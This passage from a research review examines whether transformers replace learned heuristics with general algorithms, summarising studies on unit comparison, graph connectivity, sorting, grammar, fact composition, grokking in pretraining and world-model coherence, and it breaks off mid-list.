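*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) provides further evidence for heuristics, on a different task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The general method is to convert both quantities to one unit and compare them. A heuristic method would weigh two separate cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. Here the cues conflict, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre.

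The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. To compare explanations, Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to the strength of a language model's preference for one answer. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, the true difference between the quantities (on a logarithmic scale) explained 69% of the variation. Two cues alone, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82%. Among close comparisons, the true difference explained 2% and the two cues explained 76%.

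The 2% is weaker evidence against conversion than it looks, because the true difference hardly varies among close comparisons and so can explain little. The 76% is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model still had systematic preferences in these cases and that they followed the separate cues. Changing the internal directions associated with the cues also shifted the answers more effectively than changing those associated with converted quantities. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that heuristics explain the behaviour better than conversion alone does, which allows for some exact conversion as well.

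### What the evidence means for premise 5

The same language model may therefore use a fairly general procedure for one task and heuristics for a closely related one. For addition, it is still unclear whether the heuristics come before the algorithm or are parts of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, the same model in which Nikankin and colleagues had seen heuristics accumulate. The heuristic neurons may be parts of the rotation, in which case training was gradually assembling the algorithm, or they may be independent rules that the model was still adding when training stopped.

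Premise 5 requires an established bag of heuristics to give way to a separate algorithm, which did not happen in either case. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by fitting the helix at each of Pythia's published checkpoints and measuring how much of the heuristic neurons' activity a few shared circles explain.

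## What decides between a heuristic and an algorithm in controlled tasks

Researchers can't easily tell whether a language model has replaced its heuristics with an algorithm, because nobody knows all the solutions it could use. With small artificial tasks, they can choose one that has a known heuristic and a known algorithm, train many networks on it and check which solution each network has learned.

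These experiments also test the argument that when a heuristic makes no errors on its training data, only different data or a pressure toward simplicity that favours the algorithm can remove it, because training has no errors to correct.

### Finding connections in a graph

A graph consists of nodes, some joined by edges. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to decide whether a path of edges connects each pair of nodes in a graph. Each training graph had 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of an edge between any two. A two-layer transformer got every pair right in nearly all new random graphs, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate groups of ten nodes with every possible edge inside each group.

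The distance between two connected nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter of a graph is the largest such distance. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can, with suitable weights, solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. They also prove that no setting with non-negative weights solves every graph beyond that limit. One layer can therefore handle diameters of up to three, and two layers can handle diameters of up to nine.

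The algorithm behind this limit uses the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and for each node paired with itself, and a 0 elsewhere. An entry of A³ counts the three-step walks between two nodes, where a step may stay in place, so a positive entry means that the nodes are at most three edges apart. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so it triples the distance covered.

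The heuristic uses each node's degree, which is its number of edges. Two high-degree nodes usually belong to the same large part of a random graph, so the product of their degrees is a fair guide to whether they are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if relabelling the nodes does not affect how a layer works, the layer's weights split into one part that computes powers of A and another that computes scores from degrees.

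A five-node example shows how the two parts compete in a one-layer model. Suppose one training graph is the chain 1–2–3–4–5, and another is the same chain without the edge between 3 and 4. The table gives both scores for node 1 paired with each other node, counting every node as its own neighbour.

| Pair | Full chain: A³ | Full chain: degree product | Broken chain: A³ | Broken chain: degree product |
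|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In this model, any positive score counts as a connection. The algorithm's only mistake is missing the connection between nodes 1 and 5 of the full chain, which are four edges apart. Only the heuristic can raise that pair's score, but it gives the same score of 4 to nodes 1 and 5 of the broken chain, which are not connected. Training on the full chain therefore strengthens the heuristic, and training on the broken chain weakens it.

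The loss function determines which effect is larger. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, a score z corresponds to a connection probability of p = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a constant. Training pushes the score of an unconnected pair down with strength α and that of a connected pair up with strength α(1 − p)/p. The upward push is only about 0.01α for a pair to which the algorithm already assigns p = 0.99, but it is 99α for a distant pair with p = 0.01, so a few distant pairs can outweigh many unconnected ones. If c distant connected pairs and d unconnected pairs have the same degree product, the pushes balance at p = c/(c + d), the fraction of these pairs that are connected in the training data.

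Without graphs beyond the limit, c is zero and the heuristic contributes only mistakes. When Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model only on eight-node graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic part grew to nearly 100% of the weights by their measure. Models trained on diameters of up to 2 did not extend the algorithm to longer chains. Models trained on diameters of up to 4 relied partly on the heuristic, although a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

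The same change worked in standard two-layer transformers. After Ye and colleagues removed training graphs with a diameter above 9, the models solved the two chains and did better on the two dense groups. Weight decay was a weak 0.0001 with and without the restriction, so the improvement came from the data. Longer training probably would not have had the same effect, since the unrestricted model had already trained for a million steps on a billion graphs. Weight decay has a smaller role in the theory, where it removes the heuristic if the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly.

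The degree heuristic made mistakes on unconnected pairs in the training data, but training kept it because it reduced larger errors on examples the algorithm could not handle. A heuristic can therefore remain after training despite its errors if the network has no better way to handle the examples where it helps.

Adding layers did not help the original models, which fits the theory less well. Three layers can cover a distance of 27, and no graph with 20 nodes has a diameter above 19. Ye and colleagues suggest that models also need training graphs with diameters close to the maximum distance they can cover, which random graphs of this size would rarely provide for a deeper model.

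### Copying by content or by position

In a second task, the heuristic makes no mistakes in training. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, gave transformers sequences in which a "trigger" token appears twice. When the trigger appears again, the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. An induction head, a kind of attention head common in language models, solves this by finding the earlier trigger and copying the token after it.

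In the training data, the same number of irrelevant tokens came before each trigger, so the answer could also be found from position alone. With three irrelevant tokens before each trigger, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is always at position 5. A model can learn "from position 9, copy position 5" without using the trigger. This rule fails on a test sequence with one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five between the two triggers, because the second trigger is still at position 9 but the answer is at position 3.

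Kawata and colleagues prove that the variety of distances decides which solution the model learns. Let q_ℓ be the share of training sequences with ℓ irrelevant tokens before each trigger. They define the max-sum ratio as

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

The numerator measures the strongest positional rule. Each distance needs its own rule, so a wider range of distances divides the training signal among more rules. The denominator measures the induction head, which does the same thing at every distance and so gains from all of them. The division by ℓ arises because untrained attention spreads evenly over the whole sequence, which weakens the signal from long sequences.

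R is 1 when ℓ is always 3, 0.27 when ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, and 0.20 when the range is 10 to 15. The model learns to copy by content when R is below a threshold roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens. More triggers make this harder because the induction head has to learn a link for each one. In the attention weights of models trained with ℓ fixed at 3, the strongest link ran from position 9 to position 5. With ℓ from 3 to 8, the positional links were weaker and the links between triggers dominated.

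The proof covers a one-layer model after a single large training step on each of its two weight matrices. In a three-layer transformer with ordinary training, a wider range of distances also improved copying on irregular sequences, though the transition was less sharp.

The training data again affected which solution the model learned. More varied data made the positional rule less efficient, much as more training examples do for a memorized table, even though the rule was right on every training sequence at every setting. The argument about errors is therefore too narrow, because data can favour an algorithm even if the heuristic never fails on it. However, the theorem describes which solution develops first, and does not show that varied data would remove a positional rule once a model had learned it.

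### Parallel shortcuts and shared layers

Many tasks seem to require one step after another, but a transformer has few layers and processes all positions at once. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers handle automata, systems with a limited number of states in which each input symbol can change the current state. A simple automaton computes the parity of a string of bits by switching between even and odd at each 1.

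Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a solution that needs far fewer layers than the task has steps. A shortcut can still be exactly correct. A network can first combine the effects of neighbouring symbols, then combine those pairs into fours, and so on, which covers 100 steps in seven rounds. They prove that transformers can do this for every automaton. An Othello game has sixty steps and would take six rounds, so having only eight layers does not by itself rule out a general solution. But the width this construction needs grows with the number of states, and Othello has an enormous number of possible boards.

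Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. The parity networks did much worse on strings with an unusual number of 1s. They seem to have counted the 1s and then converted the count to even or odd. This method is sound, but it requires learning the answer for each count. Only about one in two billion random 100-bit strings contains 80 or more 1s, and the networks trained on at most a million strings, so they had no training on such counts.

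Recurrent networks, which apply the same update at every step, kept perfect accuracy on these strings and on longer ones. So did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to output each intermediate state, with attention biased towards recent positions. This fix changed the training data and the model's design, and did not rely on longer training or stronger regularization.

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compares two designs on the same data. BERT has separate weights in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. The task was to work out the variables in a chain of definitions, such as a = +1, b = −a, c = +b and d = −c, given in shuffled order. Both models learned to solve chains of four. ALBERT could also work out a fifth and sixth variable, but BERT was right about half the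 time on those, no better than guessing.

To see why, Redman and colleagues examined versions with six layers and one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, each definition attended mainly to the one before it in the chain, as expected if the network repeats a single step. In BERT's later layers, attention concentrated on one token in the first definition. ALBERT also needed at least four layers for chains of four, while two were enough for BERT, which fits this interpretation. The evidence is indirect, and Redman and colleagues say causal tests are needed to show that ALBERT runs a loop.

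ALBERT also has fewer weights than BERT, but that does not seem to explain the difference. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues trained a narrow BERT with about as many weights as ALBERT, and it failed even on chains of the training length. Sharing weights restricts a network to solutions that repeat the same operation. This is a form of simplicity, but the designer imposes it before training, whereas the transience claim depends on a pressure that acts during training.

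In another experiment, Redman and colleagues trained the small models on part of a larger task and then on data that gradually combined the parts. ALBERT ended up about as accurate as when it trained on the full task from the beginning, but BERT did not. They conclude that BERT's shortcut had become entrenched. Data that would lead a new network to a better solution may therefore not do so for a network that has already learned a shortcut.

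### Two ways to sort a list

Sorting provides a direct test of longer training. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers. One attention layer is enough for this task. When they switched off the second, some networks still sorted perfectly and others failed almost completely.

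The networks that don't need the second layer use a single-stage method. Their attention spreads over the correct next number in the sorted list and several slightly larger ones, and later parts of the network select among them. In the two-stage method, the first attention layer handles numbers that are close together and gives the second an upper limit for its search. Suppose the last number was 40 and the first layer attends to 52. The second layer then attends mainly to numbers between 40 and 52 and might select 47. At typical distances, the second layer's attention is strongest on the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

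Both methods sort lists of 16 almost perfectly, but only the two-stage method works on much longer lists. The single-stage method fails when numbers are close together, as they are in long lists. If the numbers go up to 256, neighbours in a sorted list are about 15 apart on average when the list has 16 numbers and about 2 apart when it has 128. Even in a short list, the single-stage method cannot sort a run of consecutive numbers, but such runs are so rare in the training data that this weakness has almost no effect on the loss.

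Training for longer did not change which method the networks used. They reached perfect accuracy early and normally trained for 60,000 steps. Gatmiry and colleagues continued training one set of 775 networks to 100,000 steps. None of these networks switched between the two methods, though 16 lost the ability to sort.

The starting weights had a much larger effect. With equal starting scales in both layers, 26% of networks learned the two-stage method. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.010 to 0.013 increased the share to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. The researchers suggest that whichever layer starts with larger weights develops first, so the second layer may never become useful if the first has already solved the task.

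Training on longer lists could fix a particular weakness without changing a network's underlying method. Longer lists contained more closely spaced numbers, and with lists of 64 even single-stage networks could sort runs of consecutive numbers. However, they then made more mistakes on widely spaced numbers. The share of two-stage networks did not rise or fall steadily with list length.

Only the starting weights differed between networks in the main experiment, so neither the data nor a pressure towards simplicity determined which method each network learned. Gatmiry and colleagues did not test different strengths of weight decay, so stronger weight decay might still favour one method, though not necessarily the better one. All networks with narrow embeddings used the two-stage method and none with wide embeddings did, possibly because wide networks can tell numbers apart with smaller weights.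 If so, a preference for small weights could favour the method that fails on long lists.

However, single-stage networks did better on long lists when the task was to find the smallest number. In sorting, even single-stage networks worked on longer lists when each layer had a second attention head. Whether a network's method counts as a heuristic can therefore depend on details other than its overall plan.

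### When longer training does replace a rule

The clearest evidence against the argument comes from grammar. To turn "The dog will chase the cat that has slept" into a question, one can move the first auxiliary verb to the front. This linear rule fails for "The dog that has barked will sleep", where it moves "has" instead of "will". The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause and works for both sentences. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers on questions that fit both rules and tested them on sentences where only the hierarchical rule works.

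Accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off early, and earlier studies had stopped at that point. Average accuracy on the test sentences was then below 40%, but by 300,000 steps it had more than doubled. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. It is closer to what premise 5 requires than the change from a memorized table is, because the linear rule also works on new ordinary sentences. However, the early networks did not follow that rule strictly, or they would have scored zero on the test sentences. Most networks of intermediate depth generalized, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. The weights grew at every depth, so a falling parameter norm does not explain the change.

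*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found a likely reason in another part of the training data. The standard dataset also contains statements that the model only has to repeat, some with a clause in the middle, like the one about the dog that barked. Without these statements, all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the statements had a clause in the middle, most networks learned it.

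The linear rule was right on every training question, but the network also had to predict the words of the statements, and sentence structure helps with that. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes earlier Bayesian work that similarly found that a hierarchical grammar can be the simpler explanation of speech addressed to children. In the grammar experiments, the data determined which rule the network learned, and long training gave the data time to take effect. Whether a heuristic leaves errors to correct therefore depends on everything the network learns with the same weights, which matters for language models because they learn many tasks at once.

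The change is not always final. When Qin and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of sentence types, some settled on one rule, while others kept switching between the two. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed stable throughout.

### When weight decay makes the difference

In one experiment with fixed training data, simplicity pressure from weight decay determined whether models generalized. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, defined eight random rearrangements of 16 symbols and trained small transformers to apply two of them in succession. The training data covered 45 of the 64 possible pairs. Accuracy on the other pairs was about 15% without weight decay and 91% with a suitable constant decay. A decay only a few times stronger prevented generalization for most of the initial weight scales tested.

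The timing of weight decay also mattered. Applying it for only a quarter of the 20,000 steps worked about as well as applying it throughout if that quarter fell in the middle of training, but failed if it was the first or last quarter. The last quarter left no time for further training afterward, so that failure does not prove that the earlier solution had become permanent. The mid-training result did not extend to modular addition, where constant weight decay worked better.

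Ali's networks replaced or avoided memorization rather than a heuristic, so the result supports premise 2 more than premise 5. Simplicity pressure can also favour a heuristic, as in an example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). Suppose a model has to recognize strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s, and trains on all strings of up to four bits. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" classifies all of them correctly. If that rule is simpler for the network than comparing the two counts, stronger simplicity pressure will make the network more likely to learn it. Adding 000111 to the training data would rule it out.

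## Delayed generalization in multi-step reasoning and language-model pretraining

Most of the networks that grokked learned small tasks with a single rule. A language model also has to store many unrelated facts and combine them in ways its training text never did. Researchers have looked for grokking under these conditions by training small transformers on invented facts and by tracking language models during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text.

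### Combining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 relations to others, which gave 40,000 stated facts of the kind "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data also contained inferred facts that combine two stated ones, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The network had to give the final answer without writing down the linking entity, Michelle.

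The researchers reserved 5% of the stated facts. They trained the network on each reserved fact by itself but never on any fact inferred from it. They could then test the network separately on new combinations of ordinary facts and on combinations of two reserved facts.

Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. Until then, accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts never rose above 9.2%. It approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. On combinations of reserved facts, the network still failed completely after 2 million steps.

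In a second task, the network had to compare two entities by an attribute such as age. The stated facts gave the values of 20 attributes for each of 1,000 entities, and the inferred facts were comparisons, for example that one entity is younger than another. The network again generalized only long after it had fitted the training data, but this time it also succeeded on reserved facts.

### Why composition fails where comparison succeeds

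Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the network stores its facts. They decoded its internal states into entities and relations, and replaced individual states with those from a slightly different question to see whether the answer changed.

In the composition task, the first five layers look up the first fact and produce the linking entity, and the remaining three look up the second fact. The researchers could already decode the linking entity when the network had just fitted its training data, but replacing the hidden state that encoded it hardly affected the answer. That state's influence grew during the long delay before generalization, as the upper layers learned the second step.

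Layers in a standard transformer do not share weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up. Training on inferred facts creates these copies for ordinary facts. A reserved fact appears in training only by itself, so one copy in the lower layers is enough to recall it. A second copy would not lower the training loss, and weight decay would tend to remove it. When the network had to combine two reserved facts, it produced the correct linking entity but failed at the second step.

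In the comparison task, the network's lower layers look up both values at the same time, and its upper layers compare them. One copy of each fact is enough, so reserved facts are as accessible as ordinary ones.

The composition network therefore grokked but still ended up with a heuristic, because its method works on new combinations of some facts but not others. Premise 2 of the transience claim fails for the reserved facts because nothing in training favours the fully general solution.

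The comparison task supports the claim better. In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld the attribute values of some entities and gave the network only comparisons between them and other entities. After long training, the network correctly answered 99.3% of questions comparing two entities whose values had been withheld. It could also state most of the missing values, although no training example contained them. This network had built a structured model of its data that went beyond what it was trained to output.

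### The ratio of inferred to stated facts

The length of the delay depended on φ, the number of inferred facts in the training data divided by the number of ordinary stated facts. A rough count of what each circuit must store explains why. With A ordinary facts, a memorizing circuit stores every stated and inferred fact separately, while the general circuit stores at most two copies of each stated fact:

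memorizing: (1 + φ)A
general: at most 2A.

At φ = 7.2, memorization requires at least 4 times as much storage as the general circuit, and at φ = 18, at least 9.5 times. The network generalized sooner at higher ratios. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so generalization was hardly delayed. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, as the efficiency account predicts.

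Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not change the relative timing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. The two findings are compatible, because extra examples in modular addition increase only the amount that the memorizing circuit must store. New entities bring new facts that the general circuit must store as well, so the storage needed by both circuits grows together.

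### Other ways to reach the same result

If separate copies are the problem, sharing weights between layers should help. Wang and colleagues found that a network whose upper four layers reused the weights of its lower four learned to combine reserved facts, though much later than it learned to combine ordinary ones. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), a follow-up from the same research group, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues passed the input through one four-layer block several times. These networks first fitted the training data, then generalized to new combinations of ordinary facts, and finally to combinations of reserved facts. Reaching the last stage took about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer network did not reach it however long it trained.

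He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* whether the long wait is necessary. Their network, which also shared weights, fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to produce the correct linking entity for reserved facts, but it did not answer reliably until about step 1,000,000. They then trained another network with extra questions that each combined one reserved fact with one ordinary fact. The reserved fact was the first step in some of these questions and the second step in others. This network could combine two reserved facts within 300,000 steps, although no training question had done so, and its linking entities could be decoded in the same way.

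He and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same reasoning path, which forms early for ordinary facts, and that the long training afterward only connects more facts to it. Their experiment shows that fuller training data can replace most of this long training. The evidence that the path forms early is weaker, because they identified the path by decoding the linking entity. In Wang and colleagues' network, the linking entity was decodable well before it had much influence on the answer. He and colleagues also used a ratio of 18, at which a network hardly goes through a memorizing phase for ordinary facts. Their result is therefore more informative about how a circuit extends to new facts than about how it replaces memorization.

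He and colleagues trained another network on extra questions that used reserved facts only in the second step. Its test accuracy also rose late, but it answered correctly without first producing the correct linking entity. They call this "fake grokking", and it is another reason not to infer which algorithm a network uses from the shape of its accuracy curve.

They then continued training the networks on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones and combinations of the old ones. Networks with the two-step circuit could immediately combine a new fact in the first step with an old fact in the second. When the new fact belonged in the second step, they found the linking entity but not the answer, so even this circuit does not work for every stored fact. The quickly trained network transferred as well as the grokked one, while the network with fake grokking could not combine new facts with old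 ones.

A mismatch between internal formats may explain such failures. In the looped networks studied in *DiscoLoop* (2026), the linking entity can often be decoded after the first pass, but the internal state at that point differs from the list of numbers that normally represents the entity as an input. Replacing the state with that list nearly closed the gap between ordinary and reserved facts without further training.

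An ordinary transformer can also learn to combine reserved facts if the data present them in a suitable form. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated every stated fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position where the second step takes place, but added no new combinations. Accuracy on reserved facts still rose late but eventually became perfect, whereas without the change it stayed near zero. The method failed when only the reserved facts appeared in the new format, and it worked only partly when some of the reserved facts were left out. Without any inferred facts in training, the network could not combine even ordinary facts.

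### Sentence structure and network depth

Murty and colleagues observed the late change from a linear to a hierarchical rule both when the network formed questions and when it changed the tense of a verb. In "the dogs near the cat barked", the verb becomes "bark" in the present tense because it agrees with "dogs" and not with the nearest noun. With long training, average accuracy on sentences that require the hierarchical rule rose from below 50% to about 80%. Accuracy also rose late on a task that required matching nested brackets of 20 types.

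Among networks with 2 to 10 layers, those of intermediate depth did best on both grammar tasks. Some earlier studies found no hierarchical generalization, perhaps partly because their networks had either one to three layers or twelve.

Networks of the best depth also came closest to building up a sentence phrase by phrase. However, the phrase structures recovered from networks of every depth moved closer to correct grammar during training, even when the network never generalized. A network's internal computation can therefore become more structured while its behaviour still follows the wrong rule.

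### What memorization means in pretraining

All these networks trained on the same examples many times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so the classic test for grokking does not apply. A model's loss on a passage it has not seen before already measures generalization, and without repetition no large gap can open between training and test loss. The loss also stays well above zero, because no model can predict every next word. Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining therefore have to redefine what it means for a model to have fitted its data.

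### Routing in a mixture-of-experts model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers used training text and benchmark questions from mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

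Li and colleagues count a passage as memorized from step t* if, at every checkpoint from then on, its average loss per token is at most ε and within δ of its final value. They group passages by t*, and group benchmark questions by the step from which the model answers them correctly almost every time. They then match each group of questions to the group of passages with the most similar text. In the matched mathematics groups they present, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages whose loss levelled off later. They call this local grokking because each group of data has its own timing.

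This definition of memorization is much looser than the one in the modular experiments. To check their method, Li and colleagues varied ε between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−1.5), or about 22%, and at a loss of 2.0, about 14%. A network that has memorized an addition table gives the correct answer a probability close to 100%. Li and colleagues also point out that low loss on text the model has not yet trained on comes from combining what it has learned elsewhere, which earlier studies might have called generalization.

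The jumps in accuracy are also weaker evidence than they appear. The questions in each group were selected because the model began to answer them reliably at the same step, so the group's accuracy must rise at that step. The only informative result is whether the model learned the passages before or after it began to answer the questions, and similar wording does not establish that learning the passages helped with the questions.

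The routing results are more informative. Li and colleagues recorded each passage's route as a list of the experts that carried most of the routing weight in each layer. They compared two routes by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. After the loss on a group of passages had levelled off, the average distance between their routes fell, most steeply in the early layers, although it rose in the final layer. Routes also became more consistent from one layer to the next. The distance between mathematics and code passages did not fall steadily, so the convergence was not an effect on all routing.

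| Measure | Correlation with benchmark accuracy, across the four areas |
|---|---|
| Distance between routes | −0.98 to −0.93 |
| Consistency between layers | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.07 to 0.79 |

These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Any quantity that changes steadily during training, including the number of steps completed, will correlate strongly with rising accuracy. Still, the routing measures correlated with accuracy much more strongly than training loss did, and Li and colleagues found the same trends in a second mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters.

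The study therefore gives good evidence that a language model's internal organization keeps changing after its loss on particular passages has levelled off, as progress measures had shown for modular addition. It does not identify a memorizing circuit or a general circuit that replaced it, and the researchers did not alter the routes to test whether sharing them improves the answers.

### A closer analogue in grammar

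Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the earlier study for having no validation set and for fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, which may have affected the results. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred correct sentences to slightly altered, incorrect ones. In place of the missing split between training and test data, they divided the test sentences by exposure, counting a sentence as exposed if its critical phrase, such as "this sketch" or the incorrect "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

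The table gives the results for the 60-million-parameter model, which the researchers trained with three seeds. The lag is the number of steps between 80% accuracy on exposed examples and 80% accuracy on unexposed ones. To test whether a lag could be due to chance, they compared it with the lags from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes.

| Grammatical pattern | Lag in steps | Seeds with a significant lag |
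|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" constructions | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

This is the closest replication in ordinary pretraining so far, but the effect is much milder than classic grokking. Accuracy on unexposed examples rose only a few hundred steps after accuracy on exposed ones. The six patterns were also selected from a benchmark of 67. Muckatira and colleagues excluded, among others, patterns that the models learned very early and patterns on which accuracy on unexposed examples never reached 80%. The results therefore cannot show how often models generalize late or fail to generalize at all.

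Exposure may not cause the lag either. Phrases in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and random splits do not control for this. In addition, a phrase counted as exposed if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have reached high accuracy on some exposed examples before training on their phrases.

Muckatira and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model by representing each grammatical contrast as the difference between its internal states for the correct and the incorrect sentence. After the models had generalized, these differences spread over more independent directions than at the start of training, whereas in modular arithmetic the embedding became simpler. The two measures describe different parts of a network, but the grammar result provides no evidence that a simpler solution had replaced a more complex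 one.

### Switching back after trillions of tokens

The strongest evidence against a lasting change comes from much larger models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus on prompts that encourage the use of a shallow rule. In one prompt, a list of simple sums happens to have the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the next problem is 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern will give the next number in the sequence.

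The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 answered 81% of such problems correctly after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and found it in several other tests. In one, they gave the model about 90 unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical person. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model named the person about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions that depended on knowing who the person was swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

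Ordinary noise does not explain these swings. Accuracy on ten standard datasets stayed stable, and the swings remained when the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting correct answers. One more training step barely changed the model's answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Too little training is also an unlikely cause, because the models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard formula recommends for their size.

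Wen and colleagues argue that this contradicts the view that models change once, from shallow patterns to general solutions. Their tests measure which method a model uses when a problem encourages a shallow rule, so a model that scores zero may still be able to subtract. The general method and the heuristic apparently coexist, and further training repeatedly changes which one prevails. This is a problem for premise 4, which requires the general solution to last, and for premise 5, since the heuristic never disappears.

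Larger models used the general method more often. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining, while the larger model often succeeded. But the larger model switched back and forth too, mostly on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned earlier, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which prevail. They have not identified the circuits, so this remains a hypothesis.

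They did test the role of data for the prompts with consecutive answers. Starting from one checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, they continued training on text that had favoured either subtraction or pattern-copying in the original run. The model then mostly used whichever method the text had favoured, while training on randomly chosen text left it switching between the two.

An earlier checkpoint was a better starting point for further training than the final one. After training on mathematics, a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 29.8% for one from 4.9 trillion. The researchers had picked these two because the earlier one did well on their tests and the later one did badly. When they sampled more checkpoints, including the last one from pretraining, the one from 4.5 trillion tokens still generalized best.

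## Whether training makes a navigation model's map coherent

The transience claim is about incoherent world models, but most of the experiments that bear on it measured accuracy or identified circuits. Vafa and colleagues measured coherence in transformers that give taxi directions in Manhattan. Other researchers have since examined the internals of the same transformers and followed a similar one through its training. These studies provide some direct evidence on whether training makes an incoherent map coherent.

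### Two measures of coherence

Vafa and colleagues treat the world as a finite automaton. It has a limited number of states, and for each state and token it either gives the next state or marks the token as illegal. In their city, a state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and a token is a turn such as "north-east". A model recovers the automaton if, after every history, it accepts exactly the continuations that are legal from the resulting state. A transformer gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if each of its tokens gets more than 1%.

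They prove that a model that never errs about which next tokens are legal has recovered the automaton, although a model that rarely errs may still be far from recovering it. Their example is a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If each column holds up to 1,000 discs, it has 1,001 possible heights, and it is full at only one of them. Every column is therefore open in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all positions. The model predicts legal moves over 99% of the time even though it has no information about the board.

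The failure shows up in longer continuations. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of an automaton without redundant states, some continuation, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. For example, if a column has three free spaces on one board and five on another, three more discs in it are legal on both boards, but a fourth is legal only on the second.

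Two measures follow from this.

- **Sequence compression** uses two histories that end in the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history, and the pair passes only if the model also accepts all 30 after the second. The score is the share of pairs that pass.
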